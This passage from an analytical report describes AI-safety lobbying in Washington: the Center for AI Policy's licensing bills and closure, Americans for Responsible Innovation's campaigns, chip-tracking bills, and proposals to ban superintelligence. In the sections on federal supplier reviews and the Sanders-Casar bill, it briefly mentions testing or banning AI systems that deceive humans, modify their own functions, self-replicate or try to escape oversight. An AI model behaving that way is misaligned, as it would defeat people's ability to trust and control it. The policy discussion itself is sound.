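They also disagreed about emergency powers. Reason reported that the agency's administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority, while Green-Lowe wrote that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. Both numbers could be in the bill if an emergency order could last six months but needed the president's approval after two. In that case, Chilson was wrong that the administrator could impose the full six months alone, but he could still shut down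 the industry for two months, which is a lot of power for one appointed official.

The article also attacked SB 1047, the California safety bill then before the legislature, and argued that both bills came from the same radical faction. SB 1047 required no license, but its supporters now had to answer criticism of a federal bill that did not mention it. Publishing a very demanding bill can therefore hurt other advocates as well as its publisher. It is unknown whether the link to the federal bill lost SB 1047 any votes.

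A political professional who read the bill at thezvi's request made a more practical criticism. The professional thought the bill was well drafted but considered creating a new agency a serious mistake, because an existing agency could start work sooner.

### The 2025 rewrite

In April 2025 the group published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, after Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress. Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A developer would hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were adequate. A small federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards or refuse a deployment permit.

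The government could still refuse a license, but private firms would do most of the checking. Green-Lowe argued that a legal requirement would also strengthen the auditors. Companies that hire outside evaluators voluntarily can rush them or give them only a preview version of the model, and the evaluators can do little if they object. But auditors may go easy on companies that pay them. The federal office was supposed to guard against this, and the bill gave it special powers to recruit technical staff, but it would need enough of them to spot bad audits.

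The new bill covered far fewer developers. It exempted any that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The imagined model above would have been exempt. The bill also narrowed chip reporting to wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. It kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties.

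Groups of people could sue under the bill only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. If a cyberattack cost 10,000 businesses $50,000 each, they could not use this provision because their losses would total only $500 million. The federal government could sue over major security risks on the public's behalf.

These changes addressed several of Chilson's complaints. The bill still had no sponsor when the group closed soon afterward, but there had been little time to test whether the changes would attract one.

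### Meetings, edits and endorsements

By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about 53 a quarter. At that rate, its two lobbyists would have needed two and a half years to visit all 535 members' offices once. Only about 80 of the meetings had taken place by April 2024, so the later pace was closer to 75 a quarter, still only enough to reach one office in seven. Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter, which is possible only if he was counting a fairly small group of key staffers. Concentrating on them would have been sensible, but at half an hour each, all 406 meetings add up to only about 200 hours.

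The best evidence of the group's influence is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of the bills passed. The edits, for example, gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe did not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts.

The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. On its page for *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), the House Science Committee listed 11 endorsers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so one more name from a small nonprofit cannot have added much. The group was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which also did not pass and would have spent $5 million on procedures for checking who orders synthetic DNA. That endorsement could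 have mattered more, because an office that sees no endorsements may conclude that nobody cares about a bill.

The group had a smaller success with Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican it endorsed after he promised to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to AI company heads about their voluntary security commitments, in language that Green-Lowe thought echoed the group's candidate survey. By the time its money ran out, the group had also submitted 15 proposals for the defense and spending bills.

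Others have since proposed similar tools. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license private auditors and would allow emergency orders. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports on a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. The sponsors unveiled the bill days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident, which fits Green-Lowe's theory about when Congress acts. Nothing public shows that the drafters used the group's text, and they may have arrived at audits and emergency powers on their own, since both are fairly obvious ideas.

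### Why the group closed

The group needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its ten staff, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. In May 2025 it had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks. Green-Lowe argued that it could not shrink much, because congressional offices kept asking whom the group represented and what other groups thought of its proposals, and its lobbyists needed colleagues to help find the answers.

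Raising money had been easy in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. In 2025, funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned the group down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two individuals, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. None gave him a specific criticism. Some told him they had better options, and others said politics no longer looked like an effective way to promote AI safety. The group had reached its full size only that January and had no guaranteed income, so it was very vulnerable when donors changed their minds.

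Problems inside the group are part of the explanation. Several people familiar with the funders thought that it had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Two founding team members left early after disagreements about direction. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024. Green-Lowe believed that funders read far too much into this. By his account, Larsen had found political change harder than expected and doubted that the group could succeed before superintelligence arrived. A donor could reasonably see that as a bad sign for the strategy as well as the staff.

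Another explanation is that funders set a higher bar for advocacy than for research because advocacy can do more harm. A clumsy lobbyist can turn one party against an issue or exhaust the patience of offices that other groups need to work with. A former employee at first suspected that funders opposed all advocacy, but later came to think the higher bar was closer to the truth and gave more weight to the group's own mistakes.

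The field's staffing ratios suggest a general preference for research, but that doesn't fully explain the refusals. Open Philanthropy had backed Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was willing to fund lobbying by a group with more moderate demands. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it multiplied the good a law would do by how close the law had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that his bills were less likely to pass but would do much more good if they did. Whether the group was a good investment depends on the chance of passing such a bill, and nobody can say whether that chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

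Some potential donors took the refusals themselves as evidence against the group. Outsiders cannot see whether a lobbyist is annoying staffers or making bad strategic choices, so they have some reason to follow well-informed funders who keep saying no. That reason is stronger if the funders judged independently. If each funder rejected 60% of good advocacy groups and 90% of bad ones, eight independent rejections would be about 26 times as likely for a bad group as for a good one. If all eight relied on the same opinion, the ratio would be only 1.5. The funders belonged to a small community, and some told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding, so the eight refusals were probably much weaker evidence than eight independent ones.

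## Americans for Responsible Innovation and lobbying inside Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies more conventionally than the Center for AI Policy did. It usually backs bills that members of Congress have already introduced, rather than writing a comprehensive bill and looking for a sponsor. It then recruits other organizations to support these bills and tries to get the bills into legislation that is likely to pass.

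Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a digital health company, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson, its president, is also a former under secretary of the Army and helps lead the election group Public First. In their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, the founders promised to take money from individuals and not from industry. Open Philanthropy later gave the group $3 million, which was not industry money in the usual sense, although Open Philanthropy's main donor has invested in Anthropic.

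### The lobbyists

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had eight employees in 2024. By August 2026, its *Team* page listed 36 people, though some may work for its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation. About half of those listed do policy research, and five work in government affairs. The heads of communications and coalitions both came from Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, which may help explain why ARI finds it easy to work with companies.

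Lobbyists have to disclose senior government jobs they held in the previous 20 years, so the filings show whom ARI's lobbyists used to work for.

| Lobbyist | Role for ARI | Earlier government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Doug Calidas | Staff, since 2024 | Chief of staff to Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D); chief counsel to Sen. Joe Manchin (D) |
| Satya Thallam | Staff, 2024 | Chief economist, Senate homeland security committee; White House budget office |
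| Lisa Kountoupes | Outside firm, 2024 | White House liaison to the House |
| Patrick Hayes | Outside firm, 2024 | Chief of staff to Sen. Manchin (D) |
| David Peluso | Outside firm, 2024 | Chief of staff to Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) |
| Adam Hechavarria | Outside firm, 2024 | Legislative director to Sen. Todd Young (R) |
| Jonathan Hale | Neil Hill Global Strategies | General counsel to Sen. Maria Cantwell (D); Senate Commerce Committee |
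| Narda Jones | Neil Hill Global Strategies | Legislative counsel to Sen. Cantwell (D); chief of staff, Federal Communications Commission |

The 2024 entries come from two ProPublica pages, *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* and *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The outside firm is very probably Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. Legis1 attributes $600,000 in fees to it, more than to any other firm ARI has hired.

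Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* lists several Senate jobs each for Hale and Jones, and both worked for Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Legis1 wrongly reported that they had no congressional experience and that ARI was betting on technical expertise instead of connections. The registration took effect on November 19, 2025, while House Republican leaders were trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the defense bill. Legis1 gives a hiring date seven weeks later.

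ARI also runs a small political action committee, which, unlike a super PAC, can give money directly to candidates. It gave $107,000 between January and early June 2026, according to ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Recipients included Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, and Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. Gifts of $1,000 will not decide an election, but Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that congressional offices are more willing to meet people they know are donors.

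### A reason to meet every office

ARI works on enough subjects to have something to discuss with nearly any member of Congress. A senator who has never thought about losing control of AI may still get complaints about a new data center. In five weeks of mid-2026, ARI published a case for child-safety tests for chatbots, a guide to data centers for local officials, and statements on chip exports and on a House committee's approval of the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers computing power (site listing beside Maloney, 2026, *Growing Up With Chatbots*). It has also lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against posting intimate images without consent.

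This range got Carson invited to testify at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March 2026 on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) warned Congress not to repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with Section 230. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, is a leading supporter of overriding state AI laws, which ARI opposes. Either party can invite witnesses, so Carson's appearance does not show that Cruz wanted to hear from ARI. But a group that worked only on catastrophic risk would probably not have been invited.

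Once an office is interested, ARI's policy staff supply arguments and answers to opponents' claims. ARI then looks for an ally the office would not expect, such as a trade group or a conservative think tank, and the two send a joint letter. Finally, ARI tries to get the measure into a must-pass bill such as the NDAA.

### The campaign for the AI Safety Institute

ARI's biggest campaign of 2024 was for a law to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and develop safety guidance. The institute depended on Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump had promised to repeal. ARI feared that a new president would close the institute.

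The campaign began with a request for funding. In April, ARI, the Center for AI Safety, the software trade group BSA and two other organizations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work, and more than 80 organizations signed the request, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). ARI's lobbyists also worked on the spending bill that covers the Commerce Department, according to their third-quarter report to the U.S. Senate, which lists ARI's lobbying costs for the quarter as $230,000.

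In July, ARI joined with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for large technology companies, on a letter to committee leaders. *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024) announced the letter, which had more than 45 signers. By October, committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorize the institute. Cantwell and Young led the Senate bill, and one of ARI's outside lobbyists had been Young's legislative director.

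On October 21, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) wrote to the four party leaders in Congress, asking them to agree on a final text and pass it before the session ended in early January. Sixty-six organizations signed, counting the two that led the letter. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, along with the Center for AI Policy, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

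The companies were giving up little, since neither bill would have forced them to submit a model for testing. ITI and ARI also made an argument that almost anyone could support, with no mention of catastrophic risk. They wrote that other countries were creating safety institutes, and that the United States would risk letting those countries write the rules if it didn't have its own.

Congress passed neither bill. A long list of signers shows that many organizations approve of an idea, but not that any will work hard to get it a vote. Party leaders have little floor time at the end of a session, so a bill that 66 organizations mildly support can easily lose out to one that a few people badly want.

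Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and its testing role, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 companies still submitted models voluntarily, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* put the center's budget at $15 million and argued that this was too little. ARI therefore lost its campaign, although the institute did not close as ARI had feared. Public support from many companies may have made the institute easier to keep, but no public evidence connects the letters to the administration's decision.

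### Chip exports and the defense bill

ARI came closer to changing the law with the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have required companies to fill American orders for advanced AI chips before selling the chips to China and other countries of concern. In September 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, urged senators to keep it in that year's defense bill.

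Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, had responded to the bill by denying that they were scarce. Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass pointed out that Nvidia's chief executive had just told investors "everything's sold out." They added that if there was no shortage, Nvidia could fill its American orders and still sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing. Their reply was effective, but it exaggerated that last point, because exporters would have had to certify that each sale would not delay American customers, and the paperwork alone could cost them some business.

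The Senate passed the defense bill in October by 77 votes to 20 with the GAIN AI Act in it. The vote is weak evidence of support for the chip rule, because senators had put it in a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no such provision. ARI then organized another letter from former national security officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. Negotiators still left the measure out of the final bill that December.

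Chip controls came up again in July 2026, when Senate leaders put three bills that ARI had endorsed into their draft of the next defense bill. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

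ARI probably deserves only a little of the credit. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, attributed the push to Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and called the result a win for "China hawks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three measures. Much of the tech industry opposed them, and their prospects were uncertain because Democrats had just voted, for unrelated reasons, against starting debate on the defense bill.

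### Safety reviews for companies that sell to the government

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that AI would make complex cyberattacks much easier, and the White House considered screening models before release. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a plan he could start without Congress. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to pass tests written by CAISI and NIST before releasing a model. The plan covered developers that spent at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earned at least $500 million a year from AI.

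Carson proposed testing whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He suggested that the government also consider testing for deception, self-replication and attempts to escape human oversight. To discourage political abuse, reviewers would have to step aside if their agency was in a legal or contract dispute with the developer.

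Contracts give the government convenient leverage because it can choose its suppliers. But a company willing to give up federal business could still release a model that had failed its safety review. A new president could also cancel the arrangement, so Carson asked Congress to put it into law and create an enforcement office that could impose fines. Godoy (2026) noted in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that reviews were still voluntary at the time.

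ARI did not get the mandatory system it wanted. The White House instead drew up a voluntary framework and described it to a few companies without publishing the details. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September, ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than two dozen advocates from left and right in calling for the framework's publication. ARI said the administration was by then regularly preventing model releases on criteria it had not specified, even though the framework was voluntary.

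ARI also opposed a draft clause from the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, that would have required suppliers to make their models available for any lawful use. Other critics warned that this could conflict with the models' safety limits, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*.

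### The August 2026 blueprint

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked for much more in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The proposal would apply to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. They would have to publish safety frameworks that meet binding federal standards, and regulators could never lower the level of safety those standards provide. Government examiners would check whether a developer's framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it.

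Private auditors could take over some of the first job once enough qualified firms existed, but the government would always do the second. ARI also wanted developers to report confidentially every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and to report any major change within four business days.

In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate halt to a model's development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, a much tighter limit than the Center for AI Policy had proposed. States could still pass stricter laws, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

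The blueprint does not require a license, but ARI wants work on a model to stop while the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. If regulators raised such disputes often, developers would in effect need the government's permission to proceed.

### The move into the states

In September 2026 ARI launched a branch to lobby in all 50 states and said it would hire a dozen people for it. *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative* (Rocco) quotes Carson explaining that states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front" because industry was investing heavily in them and moving fast. He wanted to reach legislators before industry campaigns did and help them write laws that would survive in court.

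ARI came late to state legislation on frontier safety. Three states had already passed laws, and ARI's work with state legislators had mainly concerned data centers and opposing federal preemption. A dozen people for 50 states is about one for every four, so they will also have to concentrate on a few states.

Congress could also take away much of the state branch's work on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules on catastrophic risk reporting, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. If it passed, the branch could still work on other subjects, such as children and workers, but those are not the main reason safety donors fund ARI.

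### The record

| Measure | What ARI did | Outcome | ARI's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law authorizing the AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Led letters with ITI | Not passed; the institute survived under a new name | None for a law; unclear for its survival |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Congress rejected it twice | Some, shared with a large coalition |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Led letters with conservatives and former officials | Passed the Senate; left out of the final defense bill | Possibly some for the Senate result |
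| Three chip control bills, 2026 | Endorsed them | Entered the Senate's draft defense bill in July | Probably small |
| Mandatory reviews for federal suppliers, 2026 | Proposed them | The White House chose a voluntary framework | None |
| Binding federal safety standards, 2026 | Published a blueprint | Not enacted | None |

Congress did what ARI wanted only on the proposed ban on state laws, which ARI opposed in defense of the status quo. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy is very hard to change. The chip bills got further than any proposal to regulate AI developers directly, probably because many members wanted to restrict China for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

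### Does a broad agenda dilute catastrophic risk?

Some people who care mainly about catastrophic risk object to ARI's range of subjects, because work on data centers takes staff time away from frontier AI and broad coalitions tend to agree on mild requests. For example, 66 organizations could sign the AI Safety Institute letters only because the request was easy to accept. The usual reply is that congressional offices listen more to a group they already know and find useful.

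The reply holds only if breadth makes ARI's safety lobbying much more effective. Suppose ARI spends a third of its lobbying time on frontier safety. Its breadth then helps against catastrophic risk only if it makes each of those hours more than three times as effective as an hour from a group that works on nothing else. The required advantage is smaller if the other subjects bring in money and staff that ARI could not otherwise get, or if some of them, such as chip controls, also reduce catastrophic risk.

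ARI's breadth seems to have gained it access, as Carson's testimony and the partnerships with ITI and American Compass suggest, and it has not weakened ARI's own demands. In its August blueprint, ARI names loss of control as a risk that every developer must address, and asks for more than any state had enacted. But ARI published the blueprint after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each proposed federal legislation, when asking for binding rules carried less political risk than in 2024.

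The Center for AI Policy concentrated on catastrophic risk and failed, but it also had less money than ARI, so its failure does not show whether working on other issues helps ARI win support for frontier safety rules. Better evidence would be a list, which only ARI could produce, of offices that first met ARI about chips or children and later supported such rules.

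## Other Washington groups, from chip security to a ban on superintelligence

Washington's other safety groups mostly ask for either less than ARI does or much more. Some want chip controls and federal testing, which they present as national security measures. Others want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work.

### Chip security

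The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, later backed the Chip Security Act in Congress. According to its list of statements, it argued for the bill in September 2025, answered critics in December and formally endorsed it in March 2026.

The bill aims to stop smuggling. In its endorsement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund put the number of advanced chips diverted to China in 2024 at 140,000. That is the middle of an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that ranged from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. The Action Fund also argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules, lacks the resources to stop smugglers.

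One way to verify a chip's location, as the bill requires, is to send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of it, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested.

Nvidia objected to kill switches and backdoors in its chips. In response, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one.

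The chip industry also doubts that tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

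The bill may also be weaker than its supporters suggest. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals and give it a year to impose the first requirements. Inspections are of little use if smugglers can anticipate them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the quoted bill text supports both findings.

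The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, signaled support for the chip bills that senators wanted in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet settled the final text. Like ARI, the Action Fund probably deserves only a little of the credit. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign policy think tank, also promoted the bill.

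### Groups that lobby on national security and testing

The AI Policy Network uses a similar pitch, although its main worry is losing control of AI. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs its government affairs, told a private gathering of lawmakers that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress ignored key national security concerns. People who doubt the argument about extinction can still support funding for safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Dave Min's office, also quotes Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, who did not think AI would kill anyone in the room but still wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research."

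The Alliance for Secure AI lobbies for federal and state safety laws. Knapp (2026), the group's senior policy manager, wrote *Congress needs an AI framework now* after a year of working with lawmakers and their staff. Knapp praised the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Hawley and Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. Knapp mainly asked Congress not to let the fight over preemption stop it from passing a federal framework.

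The Alliance also wants the United States and China to make an enforceable deal to end what its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, calls reckless competition. This proposal goes well beyond testing but stops short of a ban.

### The groups that want a halt

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to publicize the idea. Its 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause for at least six months. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 136,000 people had signed the statement by spring 2026, according to *Cheat Sheet*, a volunteer's guide to meeting legislators.

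ControlAI, which began in Britain, has been briefing Congress since mid-2025. Connor Leahy, who formerly ran the AI company Conjecture, leads its American work. The group had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), though the whole organization had fewer than 15 people in the period the report covered. *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (ControlAI, 2026), a job advertisement from April, describes one of its first American hires, who would focus on Republicans and the national security community.

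ControlAI says its supporters have sent more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. The number of senders must be far smaller, since at an earlier count about 30,000 people had sent 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, or roughly five each.

ControlAI thinks it needs much more money. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of securing an international ban within a few years. An earlier title was *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, and one reader objected that the only support for the 10% was a footnote attributing the probabilities mostly to "gut feeling." The estimate is useful as a statement of ambition, but a donor should not put much weight on the 10%.

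PauseAI US relies on volunteers in local chapters, who lobby their own representatives. It wants a treaty to stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose models until they can show the models are safe. Alon Torres, a volunteer, has published a briefing and a plan for a 30-minute meeting, made with resources from PauseAI and ControlAI. Torres writes that the plan draws on more than 140 congressional briefings, but ControlAI had counted only about 90 congressional offices a month earlier, so the higher figure very likely includes British lawmakers.

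The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about two decades on the theory of aligning AI before concluding that researchers would not solve the problem in time. It now argues publicly for an international halt, and its staff have drafted a treaty.

### What a ban would forbid

The most detailed American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Its rules vary according to what an AI system can do.

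| System | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban on development and deployment |
| Systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions or helping design weapons of mass destruction | Ban |
| Other advanced AI | Pause until a new federal department issues safety rules; afterwards, developers must submit plans before development and get approval before deployment |
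| Less advanced AI | No pause |

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the details of precursor abilities. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says a person who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison and a company could face a "corporate death penalty." The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

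The definitions are a serious weakness. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that can "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than the usual meaning, and a regulator could argue that some existing models already meet it. The ban on systems able to deceive humans could also cover existing models, because any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie. A court or the new department would have to decide which of today's AI systems were illegal.

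A regulator also cannot measure superintelligence before someone builds it, so a workable ban has to restrict something earlier in development. MIRI's draft treaty restricts computing power. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 top-end chips (by 2025 standards). Sixteen such chips would need roughly five years to reach the training limit at realistic speeds. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters and concentrate on data centers, which are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use.

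The treaty would start with an agreement between the United States and China, whose governments would track chips and check how owners used them. The Chip Security Act would provide a small part of this, since it could help locate exported chips. It would not show what the chips were computing or cover chips that stayed in the United States.

Better algorithms are a harder problem for the treaty because they let developers get the same capability from less computing power, so MIRI's draft would also prohibit some AI research. This part of the ban would be much harder to verify, because a government can't easily tell what a few researchers are working on, whereas it can count chips.

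For countries that refuse to cooperate, ControlAI suggests inspections, sanctions and monitoring by many governments, which states already use against the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, since few countries have nuclear weapons. But these tools did not stop North Korea, and one violation might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

### How far the demand has reached Congress

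In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a moratorium on building AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. The proposal's text cited the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. These citations are better evidence of influence than most advocacy groups can offer, though they show only that the drafters found the statements useful. ControlAI does not support such moratoriums, because it thinks they do not address the risk of extinction.

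Sanders and Casar announced their ban on September 3. On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference organized by the Future of Life Institute. Both wanted stronger controls on AI but disagreed on how to get them. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders asked for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted Trump to act without waiting for Congress and to cut China off from American chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI on September 16.

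The finished bill came out on September 23 with support from several employees of leading AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, asks members to pass the bill (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), so the demand has spread beyond the safety organizations.

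In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. By then, Democrats had won both chambers of the Congress that begins in January 2027. Their win improves the bill's chance of a hearing, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it, many Democrats want something milder, and Trump could veto it.

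Most opponents argue that an American pause would let China catch up. Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate limits, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. His bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on reaching them, so the objection still has some merit.

### Does asking for a ban help or hurt moderate bills?

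Advocates disagree about whether openly demanding a ban helps groups that ask for less. Those who think it hurts can point to the Center for AI Policy, which found that talk of a ban cut meetings short. Reason magazine also used the center's licensing bill to attack the much milder SB 1047.

ControlAI argues that governments will not accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence unless someone tells them plainly why they should. It reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares its recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns and recommends giving it more money. But supporting a campaign is politically much easier for a legislator than voting for a ban. The recruitment figures also don't show whether ControlAI made other groups' bills easier or harder to pass.

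Researchers who study social movements call this the radical flank effect. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that a radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Radical tactics such as property destruction produced the effect, but a radical agenda alone did not. The groups that want a ban on superintelligence mostly have a radical agenda and conventional tactics, so this result offers little evidence that they either help or discredit other groups.

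Schifeling and Hoffman (2019) found that American news coverage of climate change paid more attention to milder ideas, such as a carbon tax, after the activist Bill McKibben began urging universities to sell their fossil fuel investments. That attention has not led Congress to pass a carbon tax.

Some members of Congress already contrast their own proposals with the ban. Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, are forming an AI safety caucus. One of them, George Whitesides of California, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice" and proposed targeted rules, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. Steinhauser took a similar position for the Alliance for Secure AI, saying Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but asking for "a more measured approach."

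These statements suggest that moderates can benefit when others propose something more radical, but they are weak evidence, since the caucus might have formed anyway after a year of AI security incidents. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other House members introduced a bipartisan bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents, according to Common Dreams. Given the timing, it is very unlikely that they wrote the bill in response to the ban.

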